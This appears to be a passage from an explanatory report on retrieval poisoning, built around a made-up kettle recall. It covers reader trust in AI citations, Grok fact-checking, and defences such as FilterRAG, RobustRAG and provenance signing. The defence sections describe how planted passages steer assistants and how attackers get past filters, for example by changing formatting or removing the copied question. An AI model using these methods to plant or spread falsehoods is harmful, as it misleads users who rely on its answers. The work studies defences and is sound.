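ChatGPT was unsure about 65% of the true headlines and only 10% of the false ones, so in this set an "unsure" was 6.5 times as likely for a true headline as for a false one. That makes the last result less irrational than it looks, although participants had no way of knowing this. Treating "unsure" as a sign of truth might be a bad rule for planted claims, since an assistant may also be unsure about a falsehood that is too new for anyone to have debunked. If hesitation raises belief in such cases, the muddled answers that NPR counted as failures may do more harm than their caveats suggest.

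ChatGPT never called a false headline true in this experiment, so the results don't show what happens when an assistant endorses a falsehood. The model is also several generations old and had no web search.

### How rarely readers open the sources

Links could help readers count their sources correctly. If the kettle's owner opened the links under both assistants' answers, she would see that they led to the same page.

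People rarely open the sources cited in AI search summaries. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed web browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI Overview, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no AI Overview, and they were more likely to end their browsing session (26% compared with 16%). According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which uses the same data, 88% of the AI summaries cited at least three sources.

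The 1% figure doesn't mean that 99% of people never check anything. Many searches are trivial, and a phone may show no sources until the user asks for more. The researchers also collected the AI Overviews several weeks after the searches, by which time some would have changed, and they recorded only the first three sources.

People check references more often in laboratory studies, perhaps because they know they are being studied. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users clicked on ChatGPT's references about 12% of the time, the highest rate among the systems tested, yet most were satisfied with the answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and checked a citation in 9.77% of the answers that had any. They tended to put less trust in the answers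 whose citations they checked, but this may be because sceptical people are more likely to check.

Unopened links still affect readers. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when they had citations, even citations picked at random from other people's questions. One citation increased trust as much as five. Random citations increased it less than relevant ones, perhaps because hovering over a link showed its web address. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed real AI Overview text to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults and found that references increased trust, with invalid and invented references increasing it as much as valid ones. Suspicion of invalid or irrelevant links would not expose the planted kettle page, because the link to it is valid and relevant.

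People who want to verify a chatbot's answer may prefer to look beyond the links it supplies. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), those links made up only 1% of the pages participants visited, excluding other chatbots and AI summaries. Searching for oneself is a better habit than following the assistant's links because it can turn up a source the assistant missed, but in a data void it may only lead back to the planted page.

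### "Grok, is this true?"

On the social network X, people can tag Grok, the platform's AI assistant, under a post to ask for a fact-check. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and the Perplexity bot between February and September 2025. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called it true and the other false.

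On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. The bots did a little worse than the professionals, who themselves often disagree about ordinary posts. We may also learn little about planted claims from contested posts on X.

A chatbot that agrees with fact-checkers may be copying them. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of chatbots on claims that the fact-checker PolitiFact had already rated. The chatbots cited PolitiFact more often than any other source. Copying from a good fact-checker is useful to the reader, but it isn't a second opinion, and it doesn't show how the chatbot would do on a claim that nobody has rated yet.

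In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the posts Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true, so it doesn't simply dismiss whatever people doubt. Only 30.4% of its answers named or linked to a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. Someone who reads "true" with no source can't tell whether Grok found separate evidence or repeated the page behind the post.

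To test Grok's verdicts, Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the posts. Where the model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This is good evidence that the verdicts aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are right, because both models may have relied on the same pages.

Users sometimes run this kind of test themselves. The Quint, an Indian news site, describes a dispute on X over a post that compared two Indian states using survey data. Grok endorsed the post, and Perplexity agreed when another user asked it, but Perplexity's answer changed when someone reworded the question. An answer that changes with the wording is weak evidence, and it is weaker still in a screenshot from someone who may have tried several wordings. Breaking news is another difficulty. *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking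 Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025) reports that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers about the war in June 2025.

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew that the fact-checks came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines. The overall benefit depends on most of the fact-checks being right, and a reader who has learned to trust them has little protection against a wrong one.

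X also has Community Notes, in which users write corrections and vote on which ones appear under a post. This could provide a separate check, but only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's main sample displayed a note, and the system doesn't display notes that confirm a post is accurate. In the three months after X introduced the Grok bot, Community Notes activity was lower than the earlier trend predicted, according to research by Zhou and Hou reported in Indicator. AI systems now write some of the notes, and their share of the notes rated helpful rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January 2026. If these systems read the same pages as Grok, a note that agrees with Grok adds less evidence than one from a person who checked the claim separately.

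### When assistants help and readers doubt them

Assistants can also talk people out of falsehoods. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) cites earlier research in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22%. In its own experiment, participants judged news items about 21 percentage points more accurately after discussing them with an AI. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without the AI's help had fallen by 15.3 points. The drop was mostly in spotting fake items, which suggests they had come to rely on the AI to do it.

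*Just the Facts* (2026) analysed the conversations in two studies, of 1,290 and 903 people, and found an average of nearly 28 factual claims in each conversation about a false or mostly false belief. About 40% of the claims were specific statements about evidence. A reader can hardly check so many claims, and some of them could come from a planted page.

In the conspiracy-theory experiments mentioned earlier, which had 3,996 participants, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*) also found that models arguing against a theory produced more large changes of mind than models arguing for it. A later correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversations, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. Outside an experiment, a correction may not reach the people who need it, because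 they may not know they need one, as with the kettle's owner.

Many readers are also wary of AI. Participants in a study by Li and Aral trusted identical text less when it was labelled as AI search than when it was labelled as ordinary search results. Highlighting passages to show the AI's confidence reduced trust further, even when some of the highlighting signalled high confidence. Frequent users of AI search trusted it more than people who seldom or never used it, so the wariness may fade as more people use it.

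Attacks on an assistant's reputation can also make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting it when participants thought it was politically biased. A reader who distrusts every AI answer equally will reject accurate corrections along with planted claims. The arithmetic supports doubting more selectively, based on whether the assistant found anything beyond the page it repeats.

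### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have measured how much people believe a planted claim after an assistant endorses it. The closest is the experiment by Jones and colleagues with an assistant that was always wrong, but its errors came from the researchers' instructions, and participants never saw an outside source that the assistant might have copied. The illusion-of-consensus experiments used articles and essays that repeated a shared source, but involved no AI.

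To measure how far people mistake repetition for confirmation, researchers could randomly assign them to read a planted page, an assistant's answer based on that page, or both, and then ask how likely the claim is to be true. If the assistant did no checking of its own, people who read both have no more evidence than people who read only the page, so any extra belief would come from that mistake. A fourth group could read both along with a plain statement that the answer came from the page, which would show whether telling readers about the shared source is enough to correct the mistake.

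## Detecting planted text and limiting its influence

Readers seldom open an assistant's sources, so they depend on its developer to keep planted claims out of the answers. Developers can screen passages before the model reads them, limit how much a few passages can affect the answer, or have the model recheck its evidence. After a wrong answer, they can also look for the text that caused it.

### Filters that examine the text

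*Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) describes FilterRAG, a filter designed to stop the PoisonedRAG attack. A PoisonedRAG passage has to match the question and assert the false answer, so it contains an unusually high density of words from both.

FilterRAG checks each fetched passage d separately. A small language model reads the passage and the question q and writes an answer a. A program then counts the words in d that are close in meaning to a word in q or a, including repetitions, and divides by the number of different words in d:

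density(d) = matching words in d / different words in d.

If the density is 0.2 or more, FilterRAG discards the passage.

Suppose the kettle firm's post has 40 different words and 14 matches. Its density is 0.35, so the filter discards it. A page of guarantee terms with 150 different words and 12 matches has a density of 0.08 and stays. But a help page that reads "Did Velkar recall the K4? No, Velkar has never recalled the K4" consists almost entirely of matches, so the filter would discard it too. Density reflects how directly a passage answers the question, and a true answer can be as direct as a false one.

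Edemacu and colleagues tested the filter on four passages per question, two planted and two genuine, and gave the model at most two of them. With GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, the attack success rate fell from 88% to 3%. Accuracy was 75.6%, lower than the 83.1% when nothing was planted, mainly because the filter removed some genuine passages.

On MS-MARCO with GPT-4, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 cut the attack's success rate from 9% to 5%, but accuracy fell from 84% to 62%. Increasing the threshold to 0.3 raised the success rate to 20%. A second version of the filter replaces the threshold with a classifier trained on the density and three other features, and it loses less accuracy. But its training examples imitated the passages in the test, and the team tested both versions only against PoisonedRAG.

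Older filters look for unnatural writing by measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model, and discard passages that score too high. This can catch gibberish, but an attacker can have a language model write the planted passage in ordinary prose. Kumar and Sahaym found that a perplexity filter missed every one of the original PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions.

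They also showed that some newer filters mostly detect a side effect of how researchers built the test passages. Each PoisonedRAG text opens with a copy of the question, and they deleted only that copy. Their re-implementation of RAGuard, a filter that combines perplexity with similarity to the question, then missed 76% of the planted passages, up from 19%. A trivial program that did little more than look for the exact question had outperformed RAGuard on the original passages, missing none of the planted ones and removing only 2.5% of the genuine ones, but it missed 88% of the planted passages after the question was deleted.

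Of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 didn't report how often the filter, as deployed, removed genuine text. Even a low rate matters, because nearly everything an assistant fetches is genuine. On the original passages, RAGuard caught 81% of planted text and removed 6.5% of genuine text. At those rates, if one fetched passage in 1,000 were planted, it would discard about 80 genuine passages for every planted one.

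Other filters look for groups of similar passages. The first stage of the TrustRAG defence does this, and it removed 98% of the planted passages even without the question. But each question had five similar planted passages, and a single one, as in the CorruptRAG attack, wouldn't form a group. The filter also removed 12% of genuine passages. In another test with the original planted texts, it removed every retrieved passage for 84 of 100 questions.

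Detectors based on retrieval scores can fail when an attacker plants several passages. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested detectors that look for unusual gaps or spreads in the scores of the fetched passages. With one planted passage per question, these detectors intercepted 59 of 60 false answers on HotpotQA. With five, they intercepted none of 96, probably because few genuine passages were left for the planted ones to stand out from.

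Combining several checks may not stop an attacker who knows about one of them. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combined a text filter for new documents, a re-ranking of fetched passages by trustworthiness, and a vote among three models from different companies. The combination cut the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knew about the text filter. They got all 500 planted documents past it by changing only the formatting. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% without any defence, so the other two checks provided no protection.

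### Lists of suspect sources

A filter can also screen pages by publisher. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, compared this approach with screening the text itself. In January 2024 they collected results from Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo for searches about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives, such as the claim that sanctions on Russia mainly hurt the European Union. Of 2,183 documents in nine languages, annotators judged that 388 supported the narrative searched for.

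The team tried three methods of finding those 388 documents. They used a blocklist merged from four public collections of Russian propaganda sites, trained classifiers on the annotated documents, and gave a language model each document with a yes-or-no question about the narrative, without training examples. The table shows four of the eight systems. F1 combines the two percentages and would be 1 for a perfect system.

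| System | Flagged documents that supported the narrative | Supporting documents found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 43% | 35% | 0.39 |
| SetFit (trained classifier) | 61% | 44% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5-nano | 65% | 76% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 69% | 0.71 |

The other two classifiers scored 0.47 and 0.51, and two open Qwen models scored 0.62 and 0.66. GPT-5.4 reached 0.73 when it read the documents in their original languages instead of in English translation.

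The blocklist missed 251 supporting documents, and 69% of these were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions had failed to hurt Russia and were hurting Europe instead. It is an opinion piece, and no sensible developer would block *taz* for publishing it. The annotators recorded whether a document supported a narrative, not whether it was false, so the blocklist's low score probably understates how well it would work against invented stories on known propaganda sites. Two of its four sources date from 2017 and 2019, so a more current list might do better. The blocklist's coverage is very uneven across languages, though, with an F1 of 0.64 in Russian but only 0.07 in German and 0.04 in Hindi.

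The smaller language models tended to treat any document on the topic as support for the narrative. A filter that made this mistake might remove a fact-check along with the falsehood it debunks. People also found it hard to judge whether a document supported the narrative. Two annotators disagreed about 16% of the documents they both judged, and a third decided that most of these didn't support it.

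A blocklist wouldn't help the kettle's owner, because the fake safety site is new. A language model could detect that the page supports the recall claim, but not that the claim is false.

### Reading passages separately and taking a vote

Voting methods are designed to limit the influence of planted text that gets past the filters. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best known of these, RobustRAG. A model normally reads all the fetched passages together, so one persuasive passage can change how it interprets the rest. With RobustRAG, the model answers the question from each passage separately, and a program combines the answers. When there is a fixed set of possible answers, the program counts votes.

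Suppose an attacker plants k′ of the fetched passages. Each planted passage adds only one vote, so the attacker cannot change the result if the leading answer among the genuine passages is more than k′ votes ahead of the runner-up. This is mathematically guaranteed, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

Suppose an assistant answers the question "Did Velkar recall the K4?" by majority vote over ten passages. If the kettle firm planted three of them and the other seven all deny the recall, the assistant answers correctly by seven votes to three. If the firm planted six, the falsehood wins by six votes to four. But three planted passages can also be enough, because few pages about a kettle mention recalls. If only two of the seven genuine passages address the question and the model answers "I don't know" for the other five, the falsehood wins by three votes to two.

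Using RobustRAG, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to about 70% of multiple-choice questions when one passage in ten was planted. For questions with short free-text answers, the figure was 26% to 38%, depending on the questions, the model and the version of the method. With five planted passages, they could not guarantee any correct answers. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary pipeline.

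Free-text answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" are the same answer. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each separate answer and keeps those that appear often enough. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords, without seeing the passages again. Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version with a small model, Llama 3 8B. With one planted passage per question, the model endorsed the false answer to 20% of Natural Questions items, compared with 42% without the defence. With five, it endorsed 57% of the false answers on which the judge model gave a definite verdict. This is consistent with the guarantee, since a majority of the passages could then be false.

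*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses contradictions instead of keywords. The model again answers from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked documents. The guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are planted and that the second model makes few mistakes.

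The tie-break can pick the wrong set. In the earlier example of the retailer's support bot, the firm's post ranked first and Velkar's safety statement second. These two contradict each other, and the other three passages contradict neither. That leaves two consistent sets of four passages, one with the post and one with the safety statement, and the rule picks the set with the post because the post ranked higher.

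Shen and colleagues are considering web search, where decades of work against manipulation make top positions hard to win. Xiang and colleagues don't treat rankings or dates as reliable, because attackers can manipulate both. I find their caution more convincing for a support bot that ranks passages by similarity alone. For web search, which view is more convincing depends on how much competition the planted page faces.

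*PRA-RAG*, a newer method (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), groups the fetched passages into every possible combination of a given size and looks for a tight cluster that contains more than half of these combinations. Its guarantee holds only if most combinations are free of planted text, which can require more than a simple majority of genuine passages. For example, ten passages form 45 pairs. If two passages are planted, 28 pairs are clean, which is enough, but if three are planted, only 21 are clean. In one test with a fifth of the fetched passages planted, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%.

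Having several models vote on the same passages is a much weaker defense than having one model read each passage separately. In experiments by Mohanty and colleagues, agreement among the three models reached 0.96 out of 1 while the attack succeeded almost every time. The models came from different companies, but they had all read the same planted text.

### Counting origins instead of documents

The main weakness of these votes is that they count documents, and an attacker can buy many documents for little money. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 for 13 posts, more than enough to fill all ten places in the kettle example. A better vote would count independent origins, so that everything from one firm counted once. A developer would then need to know which documents copy one another, who controls them and which came first.

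Exact copies of planted text are easy to group, but an attacker can have a language model write each version from scratch. Looser matching doesn't reliably catch these versions. Kumar and Sahaym tested a filter for exact and near copies on the original PoisonedRAG passages, and it missed 68% of them. It missed 99% after the researchers removed the question that all the passages for a target shared.

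A developer could instead group pages by the details they share, such as the month of the recall and the loose handle. That would catch reworded copies, but it would also group honest reports of a real recall, since they would share these details too. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying. If several pages misspell the model number in the same way, they probably have a common source.

Grouping sources by owner is useful where people have to log in. A company wiki usually records which account wrote each page, so the developer could give each employee one vote. On the open web, one firm can open many accounts or register many sites, and an assistant can rarely tell who paid for them.

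The order of publication can help show which page the others copied. The date printed on a page is easy to change, so the date a search engine's crawler first found the page is a better guide. But the first page a crawler finds may be a copy of an older page that it finds later.

Suppose a developer somehow had all this information. In the next table, the kettle firm wrote all the planted passages, and the genuine denials originated with Velkar and the safety regulator, which checked separately.

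| Passages that address the question | Vote by document | Vote by origin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 planted, 7 genuine | 7–3 against the recall | 2–1 against the recall |
| 6 planted, 4 genuine | 6–4 for the recall | 2–1 against the recall |
| 3 planted, 2 genuine | 3–2 for the recall | 2–1 against the recall |
| 1 planted, 0 genuine | 1–0 for the recall | 1–0 for the recall |

Counting origins corrects the second and third results, but only by one vote. If the genuine passages all originated with Velkar, the vote would be tied. The firm could also win by publishing under two more names that the developer did not link to it.

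### When only a few sources report the truth

The last row of the table is a data void, where voting can't help because no passages contradict the planted ones. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes sense only if useful genuine passages outnumber planted ones, and that otherwise even a person couldn't answer accurately from the passages alone.

An assistant could refuse to repeat a claim until two independent origins supported it. This would stop the false recall, but it would also suppress true claims that only one source reports, and rejecting a true safety warning can do more harm than repeating a false one. Suppose Velkar really recalls the K4. On the first day, only Velkar's notice mentions the recall, and four older pages from other sources still call the kettle safe. The vote goes four to one against the recall, and the assistant tells the owner that she can keep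 using her kettle. A filter trained to recognise CorruptRAG might also discard the notice, since CorruptRAG imitates such notices.

True answers often have little support among the fetched passages, as Zhang and colleagues found, and RobustRAG's keyword version is meant to allow for this. By default, for short answers, it keeps a keyword that appears in at least 0.2n or three of the answers, whichever is lower, where n is the number of passages that produce an answer. If ten passages produce an answer, a keyword has to appear in two of the answers, so the method drops a fact that only one passage reports but keeps a falsehood from two planted passages. If only one passage produces an answer, a single appearance is enough, so a planted page in a data void gets through. A higher threshold strengthens the guarantee but removes more true information.

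The assistant doesn't have to choose between the two sources, though. It could answer that one unfamiliar website reports a recall in March and that Velkar's safety statement contradicts it. If the recall were real, the owner would learn of the notice. But a false claim would also remain in the answer, and NPR's auditors might have classed such a response as muddled.

### Checking the premise and looking again

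An assistant can also check what a question takes for granted before answering it. Asked "Why did Velkar recall the K4?", it would first search for evidence that there was a recall. But that search may find the firm's page, which would appear to confirm the recall. The check is more useful if the assistant looks where a real recall would have to appear, such as the regulator's list, and treats a missing entry as evidence against the recall. Even then, the assistant may wrongly object to true premises, as the most vigilant methods tested by Wang and colleagues often did.

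Telling a model to be careful is the simplest way to make it reconsider a claim, but it can make the model endorse more falsehoods. When Dahal and Xiong instructed Llama 3 8B to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the share of planted answers it endorsed rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions, with one planted passage per question. By contrast, a warning made GPT-5 far less likely to accept invented details in the medical test by Omar's team. The results don't contradict each other, since GPT-5 is far more capable and the tasks differed, but they show that developers have to test such an instruction on the model that will receive it.

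TrustRAG uses a more elaborate second check. After its filter removes suspicious passages, the model compares the remaining text with what it learned in training and tries to resolve any conflicts. In the same experiment, endorsement of the planted answers fell to 11% on HotpotQA and 7% on Natural Questions.

TrustRAG also caused some new errors. Dahal and Xiong read the HotpotQA responses in which the attacker's answer had appeared or disappeared after they switched the defence on. TrustRAG had prevented 16 false answers and introduced six. A program that only searched for the attacker's answer had counted 20 of each, partly because it included responses that mentioned the false answer to question it.

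The defence may also make ordinary answers less useful. When no text was planted, the judge model couldn't decide whether 147 of 200 HotpotQA answers were correct with TrustRAG, compared with 80 without it. Some answers may have become too vague to assess. Tan and colleagues add that defences of this kind do poorly when the model knows little about the subject, which is probably the case for a kettle recall.

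### Tracing a wrong answer to the text that caused it

Once someone notices a wrong answer, the developer can look for the passages that caused it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents RAGForensics, a system that takes the question and the wrong answer, fetches the passages most relevant to the question, and has a language model identify which of them caused the wrong answer. It repeats the search until no poisoned text remains among the top results, because removing five planted posts may move five more into their places.

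*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a system that narrows the search for planted text to the exact words within a passage. This would be useful for a planted sentence in a long Reddit thread, where deleting the whole thread would also remove accurate comments.

Removing the planted passages usually stops the model from giving the attacker's answer. In the Natural Questions test with five planted passages per question, Dahal and Xiong found 90 questions to which the model gave the attacker's answer only after the poisoning. When they removed the planted passages and asked again, the model no longer gave the attacker's answer to 87 of the 90.

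But the researchers already knew which passages they had planted. An investigator who doesn't know might remove one passage at a time to see whether the answer changes. That could easily fail, because several planted passages may each be enough to produce the false answer, and removing one leaves the others. Giving the model each passage separately is a better test, because in 91 of 92 successful attacks, at least one planted passage produced the false answer by itself.

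Attackers can also adapt to tracing. *InceptionRAG* (2026) reports an attack that spreads a falsehood across several ordinary-looking passages. The attack still succeeded more than 48% of the time against RAGForensics and largely evaded FilterRAG.

Tracing also can't establish that a passage is false. If the recall were real, the same procedure would lead to Velkar's notice, and whoever did the tracing would still need to find out whether the notice was true. If the passage turns out to be planted, the retailer can delete it from its collection. The developer of a web-searching assistant can only exclude the page, and the kettle firm can publish another one.

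## Tracing claims to their sources, and the rules platforms set

Developers can trace a wrong answer because they can see what the system fetched, but the kettle's owner sees only the answer and its links. To know how much the answer adds to the comment she read under the video review, she would need the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and who passed it on. That record would have to show which source the recall claim came from, how many separate origins it has, and who published them. In her case, it would show that the claim came from a single page published by a firm that sells competing kettles, and had no other origin.

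### How often citations support the text

AI answers most often show their sources through links. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), of Washington University in St. Louis, tested whether the linked pages support the text. They ran 55,393 trending searches on Google in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 AI Overviews. They used a language model to split these into single factual claims and compare each claim with the pages the Overview cited. In September, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,610 health questions to Google and checked statements in the answers against the pages cited for them. The company Oumi tested AI Overviews in late 2025 and again in early 2026.

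Two older studies covered other assistants. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

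| Study | What it checked | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims in AI Overviews | 11% unsupported |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 12,175 cited statements in health Overviews | About 43% unsupported |
| Oumi, early 2026 | Correct answers in AI Overviews | 56% not fully supported |
| EBU | Answers about the news | 31% with serious sourcing problems |
| Tow Center | 1,600 requests to identify an article | Over 60% wrong |

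The figures in the first and third rows are closer than they look, because Xu and colleagues counted claims and Oumi counted answers. An answer with a dozen claims can easily contain one that its sources don't support. Xu and colleagues found support for every claim in only 41.9% of Overviews, so 58% had at least one unsupported claim. According to The Decoder, Oumi's figure was 37% with Google's previous model, so the links got worse while the answers became more accurate.

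The gap between the first two rows is harder to explain, especially as Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims about health. They accepted support from any page an Overview cited, and the median Overview cited eight. Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages cited for each statement. Their questions also averaged 44 words, far longer than a typical search. Their estimate of the share of unsupported statements is imprecise, with a plausible range of 31% to 55%. It also leaves out the 20.8% of all statements that were factual claims with no citation.

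The 11% consists of the 7% of claims that no cited page mentioned, the 2.7% that a cited page contradicted and the 1.4% on which the cited pages disagreed. It may be too high because the team didn't read the social media pages that some Overviews cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in those Overviews, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

The products that the EBU and Tow Center tested have since changed. According to Library Learning Space's summary of the EBU study, Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 edition appears to have followed. The Tow Center test is still useful because it asked tools to identify the origin of a given text. Some tools named a site that had republished an article instead of the newspaper that wrote it, an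 error that can make one source look like two. A toolkit that the BBC/EBU team published with its study also lists wrong attribution of syndicated content among the errors developers should fix.

A link may also fail to show where a statement came from. Agnoli and colleagues scored the health answers against criteria written by physicians, and the scores were unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the text. Overviews that cited nothing scored about as well as those with citations. One explanation the researchers offer is that the system writes its answer first and then looks for pages that agree with it. In that case, the statement may come from the model's training rather than the linked page.

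### What a single-source notice would add

The answer about the kettle recall would pass the checks in all of these studies. Xu and colleagues' scheme would give it the best of five labels, "clear", because the planted page directly states that Velkar recalled the K4. A citation check compares the answer with the page, and the person who planted the claim wrote the page. Developers could therefore eliminate unsupported claims without stopping any planted ones.

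An assistant could instead add a notice such as "Only one website reports this recall. It doesn't name its operator, and the manufacturer's safety page doesn't mention a recall." The owner would then know that the assistant had found nothing else to support the claim, and she would have a reason to ask Velkar.

The simplest version of the notice requires only counting the fetched pages that make the claim. That count is an upper limit on the number of origins among them. If there is one page, there can be only one origin, and the assistant avoids the difficult task of working out who copied whom. Eight pages could have anywhere from one to eight origins. The notice is therefore most reliable in a data void, where voting among passages fails.

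The firm could remove the notice by publishing a second page under another name. A missing notice would then look like confirmation, which would be worse than having no notices at all. If a claim appeared on several pages, the assistant would have to say that it couldn't tell whether they were independent, unless it had evidence that they were.

A real recall would also start with a single source, the manufacturer Velkar, so the assistant's notice has to name the source. A reader who learns that only the manufacturer has reported the recall has good reason to stop using the kettle.

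Readers might not heed such notices, since participants in the illusion-of-consensus experiments often gave repetition too much weight even when the articles named their shared source. Readers might also start to overlook the notices if most answers carried one. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* mentions that Google has added context labels to some Reddit material in AI Overviews. These labels may help readers judge what kind of source they are reading, but they don't show how many separate origins a claim has.

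### Signed content

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, maintains a technical standard for recording where a file came from. For example, a camera that supports the standard can record the origin of a photo of a broken kettle handle.

1. The camera writes a list of statements about the picture, such as the time and the device. The standard calls these assertions.

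2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file.

3. It combines the assertions and the hash into a record and signs this with a private key that only the camera or its owner should have. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for whose key it is.

4. If an editor crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the earlier one. A chain of such records makes up the editing history.

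5. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature. It also checks that the certificate comes from an authority on its list of trusted ones and that nobody has revoked it.

If all the checks succeed, the viewer knows whose key signed the file and that the file hasn't changed since the last signature. The assertions may still be false. The kettle firm could get a certificate for its consumer-safety site and sign the recall notice, and the software would correctly report that the notice came from that site. A genuine, unedited photograph of a broken handle doesn't show that the handle broke by itself or that the kettle is a K4.

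The chain also depends on the device that starts it. In 2025 a photographer showed that the Nikon Z6III's multiple-exposure function could make the camera sign a picture that hadn't come from a C2PA camera. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates.

With AI answers, the chain usually ends at the assistant, because the publisher's signature covers only its exact file and not the new sentences the assistant writes from it. The assistant could check the signature when it fetches the page and show the signer's name next to the link. This would help most against impersonation, as with the fake video that led Meta AI to attribute a story to *Le Point*. But a missing signature is a warning only if readers and assistants can expect *Le Point* to sign everything it publishes, and most web pages have no signature. Counting signatures also doesn't show how many separate origins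 a claim has, since one firm can hold several certificates.

### Source ratings

Ratings are meant to inform readers about the publisher. NewsGuard's journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including whether a site corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. Academic researchers often combine several ratings. The score that Xu and colleagues used, called PC1, captures what several expert and crowd ratings have in common and scores 11,520 domains from 0 to 1. Reuters gets 1.000, *The New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

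PC1 covered only 60% of the pages that AI Overviews cited. Most of the rest were on social platforms or companies' own websites. The kettle firm's new site would have no rating, and Velkar's probably wouldn't either. An assistant that relied only on rated sites would ignore both the planted page and the safety statement that contradicts it.

A rating for a whole domain is also weak evidence about any one page on it, and an attacker can take over a domain that already has a good reputation. Google treats such takeovers as spam, and gives the example of casino content on a site that used to belong to an elementary school.

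Rating individual pages avoids that problem, but the criteria are easy to meet. Agnoli and colleagues scored pages on four criteria from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*: named authors with credentials, references, dates, and disclosure of funding and conflicts of interest. The kettle firm could meet all four by inventing an engineer, some references, a date and a statement that it has no conflicts of interest. Health answers whose sources scored higher were, if anything, very slightly worse (a correlation of −0.05).

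Findings can also depend on the rating used. On PC1, the pages that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.732, against 0.611 for Google's ordinary first-page results, but on another measure the difference nearly disappeared. When Xu and colleagues looked at only the first three search results, which people are more likely to read, those results scored slightly higher than the Overviews' sources.

The most contested question is who sets the ratings. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who became chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission two months later, accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that it publishes its reasons. A separate objection is that NewsGuard has a commercial interest in selling ratings. Government lists avoid that problem, but a government can use them against its critics. An assistant could show who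 rated a site and why, instead of choosing one authority, although few readers would look into it further.

### Google's spam rules

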